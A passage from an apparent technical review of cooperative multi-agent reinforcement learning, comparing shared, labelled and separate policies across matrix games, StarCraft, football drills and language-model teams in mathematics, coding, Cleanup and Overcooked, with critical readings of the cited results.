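Corrado and Hanna's remedy is a central controller that picks the joint actions during training and favours combinations that have come up too rarely, though the agents still act separately afterwards. Across 100 training runs per task, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a task where two agents push a boulder, and 10 in a foraging task. They first rescaled the rewards in some tasks so that the expected gradient pointed towards the best outcome. Better sampling would not help with the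 original climbing game, because there even an accurate average leads the agents away from the best outcome.

### Local peaks and planning in turn

*Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that policy-gradient training of separate policies can end at a suboptimal point, however small its steps are. In the paper's example, two agents earn 10 if both choose the first action, 5 if both choose the second, 1 if both choose the third, and −30 if they choose differently. If both always choose the second action, they earn 5. If each instead chooses the first action 1% of the time, they both choose it only once in 10,000 tries but differ in about 2% of tries, so the average reward falls to 4.31.

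This is a true local peak, unlike the saddle point in the XOR game, so small random differences between the agents do not lead away from it. Agents that start by choosing at random would move towards the best outcome, because the first action has the highest average reward against a random partner in this game, but agents that start near the second action would not.

Ye and colleagues avoid such peaks by having the agents choose in turn during training, with each one seeing the choices before it. In the climbing game, agent 2 can then learn to answer action 1 with action 1, and actions 2 and 3 with action 2. Once it does, agent 1's three actions earn 11, 7 and 6, so action 1 is clearly the best. Afterwards, they train separate policies to imitate the result, so the finished agents can act at the same time. They prove that this method finds the optimum if the underlying single-agent algorithm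 does and every agent can observe the full situation.

### Representation and search

A team can therefore miss the best outcome for two different reasons. In the XOR game, a single unlabelled network cannot represent the best policy, so it earns at most 0.5 whatever its weights. In the climbing game, even a shared network can represent the policy that earns 11, but training can fail to find it. A team that started with that policy would keep it, since any agent that deviated alone would lower the reward to 0 or −30.

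The remedies are different too. Optimism does not help one unlabelled network in the XOR game, because both actions have a best result of 1. Separate weights fix that game, but in the climbing game they only help the search a little and do not lead agents to 11. A shared policy that starts at random settles on action 3, which earns 5. It stays there because it cannot let agent 2 try action 2 without agent 1 trying it equally often, and agent 1's attempts earn 0.

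Renumbering one agent's actions is enough to give the climbing game both problems. Papoudakis and colleagues use a version with agent 1's actions numbered in reverse, so the best outcome requires agent 1 to choose action 3 and agent 2 to choose action 1. A single network without agent labels can now earn at most 7, by always choosing action 2. Separate networks can represent the policy that earns 11, but the average rewards for their actions are the same as before, so they also tend to stop at 7. A developer could not tell from the final reward alone which problem the team had.

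## One network that is told which agent it is

Two agents that share a policy lose half of the reward in the XOR game because they give the same network the same input. A developer can keep the shared network and add an agent label to the input. The network then computes π(a | s, i), the probability that agent i takes action a in situation s. This probability can differ between agents, so shared weights need not produce a symmetric policy. This is the main reply to the counterexamples so far.

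Terry and colleagues showed that one labelled policy can match any collection of separate policies. Each agent has a different label, so the network never receives the same input from two agents. It can therefore copy agent 1's policy on inputs labelled 1, agent 2's policy on inputs labelled 2, and so on. The agents don't need the same sensors or actions, because a developer can pad the shorter inputs with zeros and ignore outputs for actions that an agent lacks.

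However, a label does not make the search easier. In the renumbered climbing game, a labelled network would still tend to stop at 7, as separate networks do.

### A label in the XOR game

A network with two weights is enough to show how a label works. Let the label x be +1 for agent 1 and −1 for agent 2. The network computes the score w + vx and turns it into a probability of taking action 1 with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0. The two agents then take action 1 with probabilities

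p = σ(w + v) and q = σ(w − v)

The weight w affects both agents equally, and v determines how strongly the label makes their behavior differ. If v is 0, the network ignores the label and the team earns at most 0.5. If w is 0 and v is 3, agent 1 takes action 1 with probability 0.95 and agent 2 with probability 0.05, so the team earns 0.91. The reward approaches 1 as v increases further.

Training can find these values. When both weights are small, the expected reward is approximately

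1/2 + (v² − w²)/8

This is the same saddle as before. The reward falls as w moves away from zero and rises as v moves away from zero in either direction. Without a label, the two agents' updates to the shared weights cancelled on every try. With labels, if agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2, they earn 1. Their updates to w still cancel, but their updates to v add up because the agents have opposite labels and took opposite actions. The first success therefore makes their policies differ, just as it does with separate weights.

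In a larger network, the label usually has less influence. Developers commonly write it as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position and append it to the observation. This adds an agent-specific constant to each unit in the network's first layer, and the agents share all the other weights. With ten agents and 64 units in the first layer, only 640 weights are specific to one agent. Fu and colleagues therefore describe separate networks as a stronger way to make behaviour depend on the agent, but one that may be harder to train.

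### When observations can replace a label

Agents don't need a label if their observations already distinguish them. Suppose Auto always starts the day in the north of the city, Mobile always starts in the south, and each taxi sees its own position. They can then earn the full reward of 2 without a label by sharing one rule, which is to drive home if they start in the north and to work if they start in the south.

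But varied observations are not always enough. Suppose each taxi is equally likely to start in the north or the south, independently of the other. Under the same rule, the taxis earn 2 when they start in different districts and 1 when they start in the same one. The average is 1.5, the same as they would earn by tossing coins, because a taxi's own position gives it no information about the other's. If each taxi can also see where the other starts, they can use the rule when the districts differ and toss coins when they don't, which earns (2 + 1.5)/2 = 1.75.

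Memory can also help, as with the taxis that toss coins until they split up and then repeat their last trip, but that method needs randomness to create the first difference. If two agents start in mirror-image positions in a symmetric world without chance, and share a policy that never randomises, they make the same first move. That leaves them in mirror-image positions again, so they keep making the same moves, and their histories never differ however much they remember.

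Fu and colleagues built their game Bridge around this kind of symmetry. Two agents start at opposite corners of a small grid, and each has to cross a narrow bridge to reach the other's starting point. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. A square holds only one agent and the agents cannot swap places, so if both enter the bridge, they block each other. One has to step aside and wait, but nothing in the game determines which one.

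The best possible reward is −0.48. A shared policy with no label averaged −0.64, while a labelled shared policy and separate policies both reached −0.48 in all three training runs. The unlabelled policy's shortfall is probably small because one agent can wait by chance while the other advances. They are then in different positions and the network can treat them differently, so the team loses reward only for the steps it wasted before that. The two value-splitting methods did much worse, with QMIX at −1.18 and QPLEX at −1.48.

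### StarCraft and football

Larger games test whether a label still helps when agents already see different things. Fu and colleagues trained all three designs on ten StarCraft battles, in which each unit on the learning team is an agent with its own view of the fight. The table shows the median win percentage over six training runs for five of these battles.

| Battle | Learning units | Shared, no label | Shared, with label | Separate |
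|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 79.9 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 13.0 |

Adding a label raised the win rate in nine of the ten battles and made little difference in MMM2. The gain was 54 percentage points in 5m_vs_6m, where five marines fight six. These marines see the battle from different positions even without a label, but their different observations evidently weren't a full substitute for one. The win rates alone aren't enough to tell whether the labelled marines took different roles or the label helped in some other way.

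Separate networks did worse than the labelled network in all ten battles. They also did worse than the unlabelled network in seven, although they can represent every policy that it can. Averaged over the ten battles, the labelled network won 95%, the unlabelled one 82% and separate networks 64%. In these tasks, most of the harm from separate weights must therefore come from training.

The poor results probably arise because each separate network learns only from its own unit's experience, while a shared network learns from every unit's. Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results in large teams to the number of weights. Their results fit that explanation only loosely, since separate networks won 99.1% of battles with nine units but only 11.4% in one of the battles with six. The difficulty of the battle probably matters too, because networks can learn an easy one from little experience.

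Fu and colleagues compared separate networks with a labelled network on six football drills, each a short attacking situation, and the separate networks did clearly better on three. They did not test an unlabelled network. Separate networks scored in 92.4% of attempts at an easy counterattack, against 79.5% for the labelled network. Their scoring rate was also higher in a drill of running, passing and shooting (78.8% against 66.6%) and in one of passing and shooting (53.3% against 43.4%). The labelled network did better at corners, scoring in 27.3% of attempts against 21.6%, and the other two drills were nearly tied.

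In the passing and shooting drill, a value-splitting method with extra rewards for exploration scored in more than 80% of attempts, far more than either policy-gradient design. Fu and colleagues suspect that a reward for moving closer to the goal led the policy-gradient methods to a poor local optimum. If so, getting stuck there hurt performance in that drill more than the choice between shared and separate weights did. They advise always giving the network information about which agent it is acting for, and trying separate networks only when there are few agents.

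In these 2022 experiments, the labelled network already won every test battle in four of the ten StarCraft scenarios. Later methods mostly keep the pooled experience and give the label more influence. Tessera and colleagues' HyperMARL passes the label to a second network that generates the agent's policy weights, so the label can change the whole policy rather than just add a constant to the first layer. Bettini and colleagues directly control how much the agents' policies differ. Patil and colleagues use random ranks instead of permanent identities, which suits teams that agents join and leave.

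### The role prompt as a label

A developer can use a prompt to tell a language model which agent it is. For example, the same weights can write a program under one prompt and write tests for that program under another. A role prompt differentiates the agents far more strongly than an appended number, because a pretrained model already responds differently to different instructions. The agents therefore behave differently from the first training step, so training doesn't have to break the symmetry between the agents.

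Copies with identical prompts still form a symmetric team. If three copies answer the same question so that a fourth can compare their answers, the three differ only through random sampling. This often suits the task, since all three are trying to produce the correct answer.

Role prompts mostly solve the problem of representing different roles in a shared network, but one set of weights may still not learn several roles as well as separate sets would. Recent studies often test this by training adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen language model. They compare one adapter shared by all roles with a separate adapter for each role.

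*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of agents built on the language model Qwen3, in versions with 1.7 billion (1.7B) and 8 billion (8B) weights. In coding, one agent writes programs and the other writes tests. In mathematics, one reasons in words and the other runs code. In puzzles, one uses tools and the other checks the results and makes the moves. At every turn, the method samples four candidate outputs from the same prompt and compares their rewards.

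Those rewards are only partly shared, because each agent receives the team's reward plus one for its own job. The tester, for example, receives its individual reward when a program known to be correct passes its tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training.

| Test | 1.7B, one policy | 1.7B, one per role | 8B, one policy | 8B, one per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
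| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Path planning | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (coding) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

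Using one policy per role did better than sharing a policy in 12 of the 18 comparisons and worse in four. Most differences are small compared with the effect of training. In path planning, the untrained 1.7B pair solved 10% of the problems, and training raised this to 96% with one policy and 97% with two.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that separate policies help when the roles differ, as in coding, and that a shared policy can do better when they overlap, as in mathematics. The coding results give the first claim some support, since separate policies raised the smaller model's average score on the three coding tests by 2.4 points (the paper reports 3.05, which matches only two of the tests). The evidence for sharing in mathematics is weaker. It comes mainly from the smaller model's result on OlympiadBench, and the shared policy's lead disappears with the larger model. The smaller model's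 difference on AIME 2024 is one problem out of 30.

Zhao and colleagues also swapped the two separately trained policies in path planning, so each did the other's job. The success rate fell from 96% to 6%, about the same as for one untrained agent working alone, so the two policies had clearly specialized. But the shared policy also solved 96% of these problems, so one set of weights can evidently do both jobs when the prompt specifies which one to do.

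### Sharing early and separating later

The best choice may change during training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) studied a team that answers factual questions. A searcher looks up passages in Wikipedia up to four times, and a generator answers from those passages. During training, the generator may also decline to answer.

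Park and colleagues gave these agents different rewards to avoid punishing one for the other's mistakes. The searcher earns 1 if its passages are sufficient to answer the question and the generator does not decline. The generator earns 1 for a correct answer when the passages are sufficient and for declining when they are not. When they instead rewarded the searcher for the correctness of the final answer, the average score fell by 1.6 percentage points.

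They then compared one adapter shared by both roles with two separate adapters, each half the size, so both designs had about the same number of trainable weights. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate ones later overtook it and kept extending their lead. By the end, averaged over seven sets of questions, the separate adapters answered 39.8% correctly with one language model, compared with 38.5% for the shared adapter. With another model, the scores were 46.6% and 45.2%. Park and colleagues suggest that the roles first learn from each other's experience and later interfere with each other as they specialise.

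This is plausible, but the two designs also used different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. For the model whose training progress Park and colleagues plot, the separate searcher's rate was a fifth of the shared adapter's, so larger steps could explain some of sharing's early lead. The final gap of 1.3 to 1.4 points is about as large as the loss from rewarding the searcher for the final answer, so the reward design mattered about as much as the choice between shared and separate adapters.

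### One reward for every role

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, come closest to the question of whether shared reward and shared parameters work together, because every agent receives the same reward. It is 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They trained three kinds of team:

- In the revision team, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator either accepts it or returns it with comments. The generator has up to three attempts in mathematics and two in coding.
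- In the voting team, three voters answer independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- In the planning team, an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

Each team worked on mathematics and on coding, with three sizes of Qwen3 and either one adapter for the whole team or one per role. That makes 36 training runs, or 18 pairs that differ only in how the team shares its weights. The table covers the nine mathematics pairs. The middle columns give the highest percentage of problems solved during training, and the last column gives the lead of separate adapters over a shared one the last time Zeng and colleagues tested both runs at the same point in training.

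| Team | Model size | Shared adapter, best | Separate adapters, best | Later lead of separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 0.6B | 29.5 | 39.5 | 8.6 |
| Revision | 1.7B | 50.5 | 57.6 | 2.0 |
| Revision | 4B | 65.8 | 75.2 | 7.8 |
| Voting | 0.6B | 28.3 | 28.5 | −2.3 |
| Voting | 1.7B | 46.5 | 50.9 | −5.8 |
| Voting | 4B | 59.4 | 68.1 | −1.9 |
| Planning | 0.6B | 31.6 | 36.0 | 1.1 |
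| Planning | 1.7B | 52.3 | 55.5 | −1.6 |
| Planning | 4B | 69.6 | 67.9 | −9.1 |

At peak performance, separate adapters beat the shared adapter in eight of the nine pairs. Later in training, the shared adapter was ahead in five, because several teams with separate adapters got worse after their peak. One of them, the voting team with the 4B model, fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. A developer who saves the best version during training would usually prefer separate adapters, but one who trains for a fixed time might not.

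In coding, the differences were smaller. When Zeng and colleagues compared runs over equal lengths of training, separate adapters were clearly ahead only for the revision team with the two smaller models. They ran each of the 36 combinations once and treated differences under about 2 points as ties, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row.

### How roles compete for the gradient

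A shared adapter learned more slowly than separate ones in nearly every pair. Zeng and colleagues trace part of this to the way the training method averages over text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training loss is the quantity that each update tries to reduce. For N outputs, where output i has Lᵢ tokens and ℓᵢₜ is the loss on its token t, the total is

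loss = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) × Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Every output has the same total weight, so each token in a short output counts for more than a token in a long one. In mathematics, the aggregator in the 1.7B voting team wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241, so each aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as a voter token.

The aggregator contributed between 76% and 90% of the gradient, and between 91% and 96% with the 4B model, although it makes only one call in four. One plausible reason is that the gradients from thousands of tokens partly cancel when averaged, so a long output contributes less overall. In coding, where the 1.7B aggregator and voters wrote outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was between 15% and 33%.

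Sharing weights does not cause this skew. With separate adapters, the aggregator's gradient was still 78% to 89% of the total in the 1.7B voting team, but it changed only the aggregator's own weights. With a shared adapter, it also changes the weights the voters use. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, also adjusts its step size to the recent size of the combined gradient, so a large gradient from one role can shrink the steps from the others. The voters, which do most of the mathematical work, learned slowly.

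Zeng and colleagues tested this account by retraining the shared 1.7B voting team with each role's loss multiplied by its average output length. The reweighted shared adapter took 136 training steps to make 90% of the improvement that both shared runs achieved, compared with 281 for the ordinary one. Its best score was within noise of the score with separate adapters. Early in training, reweighting closed 56% of the gap in individual accuracy between the shared and separate voters, so competition for the gradient explains a good part of that gap but not all.

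The reweighted team also showed the later decline. When adapters are separate, the three voters share one and the aggregator has its own. Each voter supplies a full batch of text, so the voters' adapter takes three optimiser steps for every one the aggregator's takes. Over time the voters' outputs became more random and hit the length limit more often. When Zeng and colleagues merged the three steps into one, the team learned just as fast, passed its earlier peak and had not declined by the end of a longer run.

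Both the slow learning and the decline therefore depend heavily on settings that developers can change. Zeng and colleagues ran each of these tests once, and only on the 1.7B voting team in mathematics, so other teams may respond differently. The tests do show that a shared policy can fall behind separate ones even when its prompts clearly distinguish the roles. This failure differs from the one in the XOR game, and a better label or a larger network would not fix it.

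### Teams trained together and models trained alone

Zeng and colleagues also trained a single model to solve the problems alone and then put copies of it in every role of the three teams. Although the copies had never trained together, they did better than the jointly trained team with a shared adapter in 15 of 18 comparisons. In the 4B voting team, for example, the copies solved 71.0% of the mathematics problems, while jointly trained teams solved 68.1% with separate adapters and 59.4% with a shared adapter.

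The shared reward is part of the reason, because it also goes to agents that made mistakes. In mathematics, about a quarter of the voters' rewarded answers were wrong but earned the reward because the team's final answer was right. When Zeng and colleagues instead rewarded each voter for its own answer, the voters were still less accurate than the model trained alone, but by a smaller margin.

Only the revision team with separate adapters clearly gained from training together. In mathematics, its two agents learned a joint strategy for handling the 5,120-token limit on each response. The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and the evaluator learned to send unfinished attempts back. In one test of the 4B team, revision raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 75% with separate adapters, but only from 61% to 68% with a shared adapter.

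Each agent's action here sets up the other's next one, which Biswas and colleagues count as mutual help in Overcooked. The generator contributed most of the benefit. With the two larger models, a fixed rule that returned every unfinished attempt did about as well as the trained evaluator. The benefit also depended on the limit on response length. When Zeng and colleagues let the 4B model trained alone write up to 15,360 tokens in one response, it solved 76.3% of the problems without a partner, compared with the revision team's best score of 75.2%.

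## Small language models in Cleanup and Overcooked

Anyone watching a video game can see which agents did the work, whereas a researcher studying the mathematics and coding teams has to read long transcripts to find out. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained teams of language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights to play three games for a shared reward. They compared one adapter for the whole team with one adapter per agent and then checked whether the teams that earned a high reward were cooperating.

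### The games

In Cleanup, seven agents spend 150 steps beside a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples regrow only while the dirt stays below a threshold. The team's reward is the number of apples its members eat. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so the team does best if some agents clean while others eat.

Commons Harvest also has seven agents, who eat apples on six patches for 400 steps. Apples regrow on a patch only while at least one remains there, so a team that strips a patch loses it for good. The agents don't need different roles, but they do need to leave some apples uneaten.

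The third game is Overcooked, the soup-making game that Biswas and colleagues used. Two cooks have 400 steps to deliver as many soups as they can. Mao and Perrault used two kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can reach everything needed to make a soup alone. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so they can deliver soup only by passing onions across a counter.

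### Choosing from a menu

The models could not play without help. When a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights chose single movements in Cleanup, it fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of 5,250 decisions and did nothing in the rest. It never turned, even when it faced west and the only dirt was to the north. Reinforcement learning on these single movements raised the beam's share to 98.4%. It could not teach the model to turn or move, because a policy gradient can strengthen only actions that the model tries.

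Mao and Perrault let the model choose among short behaviours, such as eating a particular apple, cleaning a particular patch of dirt or putting an onion in a particular pot. An ordinary program finds the shortest route and makes the individual moves. At each decision, the model receives a lettered menu of the behaviours that are currently possible and answers with one letter. The program shuffles the letters every time because models tend to favour A.

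A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the list of behaviours from each game's source code. To learn when each behaviour is possible, Mao and Perrault had agents choose behaviours at random in thousands of practice episodes, and recorded whether each attempt had the effect described by the behaviour's name. The program then hides a behaviour in a given situation only if it failed there at least five times and never succeeded. For example, a cook can't choose to start cooking with an empty pot, but the list contains no advice to pass onions to a partner.

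In Commons Harvest, the untrained Qwen3 team needed only the menu to average 76.63 apples. The same team ate no apples in Cleanup and delivered 0.20 soups per episode in Asymmetric Advantages, so those games required training as well as the menu.

### The same advantage for every agent

Like Jha and colleagues, Mao and Perrault compare several attempts by the same team, four episodes at a time in Cleanup and Commons Harvest and six in Overcooked. If the team earns Rₖ in episode k, the advantage of that episode is

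Aₖ = (Rₖ − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of the team's returns in the group and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose four episodes of Cleanup produce 10, 20, 30 and 40 apples. The average is 25 and the standard deviation is 11.2, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes every agent more likely to repeat its choices from the last two episodes and less likely to repeat those from the first two.

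Every agent receives the same advantage for every decision in an episode. When agents have separate adapters, each adapter learns only from its own agent's decisions. The method also limits how far one update can change a policy, and in Overcooked it penalises policies for diverging from the original model.

If every episode earns zero, the returns are all equal and the agents have nothing to learn from, which is why training on single movements produced no improvement. Training also does little to reduce a cook's waiting if the waiting doesn't affect the return, because good episodes then make waiting more likely about as much as bad episodes make it less likely.

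With the menu and separate adapters, all four language models learned all three games. Over five training runs per model, the teams ate an average of 60 to 106 apples in Cleanup and 85 to 116 in Commons Harvest, and delivered an average of 6.2 to 7.3 soups in Asymmetric Advantages.

### One adapter or one per agent

Mao and Perrault compared versions of the method on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives averages over 20 test episodes. In the version with free-form commands, the model writes a behaviour and its target instead of choosing from a menu.

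| Version | Cleanup (apples) | Asymmetric Advantages (soups) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, no training | 0 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| Menu, one shared adapter | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| Free-form commands, separate adapters | 59.70 | 0 | 91.74 |
| Menu, separate adapters | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

With a shared adapter, the Cleanup team ate two apples in total across 20 episodes. Its return had occasionally jumped to about 55 during training and then fallen back. Mao and Perrault explain that the agents all tended to do the same job. Cleanup needs some agents to keep the river clean while others eat. In Commons Harvest, where agents can all follow the same rule, sharing an adapter reduced the harvest by only about 5 apples, much less than the normal variation between episodes.

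The agents with separate adapters divided the work without being told to. Three of them ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned the river and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. The three eaters together ate about 175 apples, well above the team average of 93.25, so these counts probably come from different episodes than the average does. Under the shared reward, this division counts as a success, whether or not it is fair to the cleaners.

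The gap in Cleanup resembles the loss in the XOR game but must have a different cause, because the agent's number and position in the sample prompts act as a label. Mao and Perrault argue that updates from different roles conflict and average out in the shared weights.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. Seven separate adapters have seven times as many trainable weights as one. Mao and Perrault cite Commons Harvest as evidence that this doesn't explain the result, but the untrained model already played that game fairly well. They also used the same learning rate for both versions, without tuning it for the shared adapter. The tests by Zeng and colleagues suggest such settings can matter a great deal.

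The ablation also used a single training run for each version. The result for separate adapters is fairly secure, because five other runs with the same language model averaged 92.85 apples. There are no other runs to compare with the shared adapter's result of 0.10 apples. Results in Cleanup can vary widely, and with one of the other language models, the full method had a standard deviation of 51 apples across five runs. A difference of 93 apples is still hard to attribute to luck alone, but one failed run doesn't show that a shared adapter can't learn the game.

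There is direct evidence that shared weights can work in Overcooked. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained small image-processing networks from scratch, with both cooks sharing one set of weights. The teams scored 278 points in Asymmetric Advantages and 199 in Forced Coordination, or about 14 and 10 soups delivered at 20 points each. Each cook sees its own position in the kitchen, which is enough for one network to give the two cooks different jobs.

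Separate adapters did not guarantee specialisation either. With free-form commands, all seven Cleanup agents ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode. The team still averaged 59.70 apples, so it could earn a decent reward without fixed roles.

### Testing each cook alone

The trained pair in Asymmetric Advantages went from almost no deliveries to 6.80 per episode, but the two cooks divided the work unevenly. Mao and Perrault found that one cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also carried out the later stages of making a soup, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Neither ever used a counter to pass something to its partner.

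They then removed each cook's partner and ran the same policy alone. One cook delivered 4 soups and the other 2, so both had learned the whole task. In Forced Coordination, the trained pair delivered 7.57 soups per episode, but neither cook delivered any alone.

The layout of Forced Coordination guarantees those zeros in the solo test, since one cook has no pots and the other has no onions. The 7.57 deliveries per episode are evidence of cooperation there, because every soup needs three onions from the other side of the counter, so the pair must have completed about 23 hand-offs. The solo test is more informative in Asymmetric Advantages, where it shows that a delivery doesn't prove the cooks needed each other.

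However, a cook that can work alone may still contribute to a team. The pair made 6.80 deliveries, compared with 4 for the better cook alone, so the partner probably did something useful. Two cooks working independently at their solo rates would make 6. The waiting cook could also have been taking finished soups from a pot that its partner had filled, since both cooks can reach the pots. A count of items left on counters would miss this help.

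The 72% figure may exaggerate how idle this cook was, because it measures the share of choices, not time. If a wait lasted one step and every other behaviour lasted four, the cook would have spent 39% of the episode waiting. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, but counting the soups each cook plated and delivered in the joint episodes would test that description better. They checked which agent took which role in only one training run, although the broader differences between the games held across five runs and four language models.

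### Measuring who depends on whom

The interdependence count that Biswas and colleagues used in Overcooked is a more precise way to detect help. They translate each action into a list of facts that must be true before it and a list of facts that it makes true. Write pre(a) for the first list and add(a) for the second. An earlier action g by one agent and a later action r by the other form an interdependence if

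add(g) ⊆ pre(r)

which means that everything g makes true is something r requires. When one cook leaves an onion for the other, the fact that links the two actions is "there is an onion on the counter".

The same definition also applies outside the kitchen. In a search-and-rescue example, a nurse can treat a victim faster after a firefighter puts out the fire in the room. The firefighter's action creates a condition for the nurse's, even though no object changes hands.

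Biswas and colleagues tested agents with 36 human participants in two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Counter Circuit, one cook can make soup alone, but passing onions across the central counter is faster. When people in Counter Circuit placed items where the agent could use them, the agents ignored 70% to 98% of these offers, depending on their training. In Forced Coordination, they ignored 37% to 41%.

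Biswas and colleagues' explanation resembles the climbing game. A hand-off earns a reward only if the partner takes the item and uses it, so agents that are still exploring seldom see one succeed. They learn to work alone first, and by the time both are competent, neither has much reason to try anything else. Forced Coordination removes this option because working alone there never earns a reward.

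### Does an idle partner matter?

One could object that an idle partner is not a failure if the task needs only one worker. If a second cook would only get in the way, it should stand aside, and a measure that penalised it for doing so would reward pointless activity. Independence can also be useful. *ROTATE (2025)*, which trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners, notes that a cook in Asymmetric Advantages can finish the task even when its partner tries to obstruct it.

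Gessler and colleagues paired cooks from separate training runs. The score stayed at 278 in the Asymmetric Advantages layout but fell from 199 to 138 in Forced Coordination, because cooks that depend on each other can fail when a new partner behaves unexpectedly. Training the cooks on a wider range of situations eliminated most of that loss.

But a second worker can help in Asymmetric Advantages. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes a version with tomato soup in which one cook's ingredients are next to the pots and the other cook is close to the delivery point. Carroll, Shah and colleagues, who built the Overcooked environment, designed the kitchen to test whether players use each cook's advantage (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). The cook near the onions should fill the pots and the other should deliver the soup.

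They estimate that one person alone in this kitchen could earn about 280 points in 1,200 steps, or 4.7 soups per 400 steps. The better of Mao and Perrault's two language-model cooks delivered 4 soups alone, and the pair delivered 6.80. That is about half of what two well-trained cooks can deliver, since Gessler and colleagues' pairs delivered about 14, assuming the usual 400 steps. In Forced Coordination, the language-model pair delivered about three-quarters as many soups as well-trained cooks, so small models' general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall in the first kitchen.

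This answers the objection for Asymmetric Advantages, but it also weakens one of Mao and Perrault's conclusions. They present the pair as a case of high reward without cooperation, but its reward was high only compared with the untrained model's. Comparing it with a good team's reward would have shown that something was wrong. The COLE and HSP pairs in Biswas and colleagues' study, which earned identical rewards, are a better example of how reward can fail to show whether agents cooperate.

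An agent's idleness can matter even when the team gets the highest possible score, if the partner doing the work is a person. Carroll and colleagues found that in one starting arrangement of Asymmetric Advantages, an agent trained alongside a model of human play left most of the hard work to that model. The score counts soups, so it doesn't measure a human partner's effort.

### How partners become idle

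Researchers knew about this problem well before they trained teams of language models. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called it the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, which introduced VDN. Suppose one football player becomes a better scorer than its teammate. When the weaker player shoots, the team does worse on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

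Sunehag and colleagues suggest that sharing weights helps to prevent one agent from becoming permanently idle. If two agents follow exactly the same rule, swapping their observations swaps their actions, so neither can always be the idle one. But a team that needs specialised roles has to include a label for each agent in the shared network's input, and the network can then learn to make one role idle.

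Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in a system called ReMA. One agent plans and monitors the solution to a mathematics problem, and the other carries out the reasoning. The agents share one set of weights and one final reward but have different role prompts. To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to one of that agent's messages and measured how much the predicted next message changed.

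Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training, the reasoning agent had much less than the planner and often returned a blank message or copied what the planner had written. The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, went from 75.0% to 74.4%. The difference of three problems could easily be noise, but training did not improve the team. Telling the agents to avoid trivial responses raised the score to 75.6% but only partly restored the reasoning agent's influence.

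Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a detail of the update. It averages over the turns of a conversation, so each turn in a conversation of T turns has weight 1/T. If the team solves a problem in two turns, each turn receives twice the weight it would have received in a four-turn solution. Conversations with an idle agent tended to be shorter early in training, so successful ones received more reinforcement per turn. (The paper says that short failures are also punished less, but the same formula punishes each of their turns more.)

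Removing this weighting reduced the idleness without eliminating it. Zhang and colleagues then added rewards for influential messages and for useful decisions to discard earlier work and start again. The full method scored 78.4%. It changed several things at once, so the gain can't all be attributed to the idle agent contributing more, but it suggests that the agent's idleness had reduced the team's accuracy.

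### Restraint in Commons Harvest

A team can also need its agents to wait. In a separate 400-step test of Commons Harvest, Mao and Perrault compared the untrained team with the trained one. The average reward rose from 76.73 to 98.29 apples, a 28% increase that they understate by calling the reward curve nearly flat. The orchard changed much more. The untrained team had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while the trained team still had about 2.5 patches alive at the end.

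The trained team achieved this by having roughly two agents harvest while the others waited. At 400 steps, much of the benefit of this restraint is in apples that the agents have not yet eaten. The difference in reward would probably grow in longer episodes, because an untrained team with no living patches can earn nothing more.

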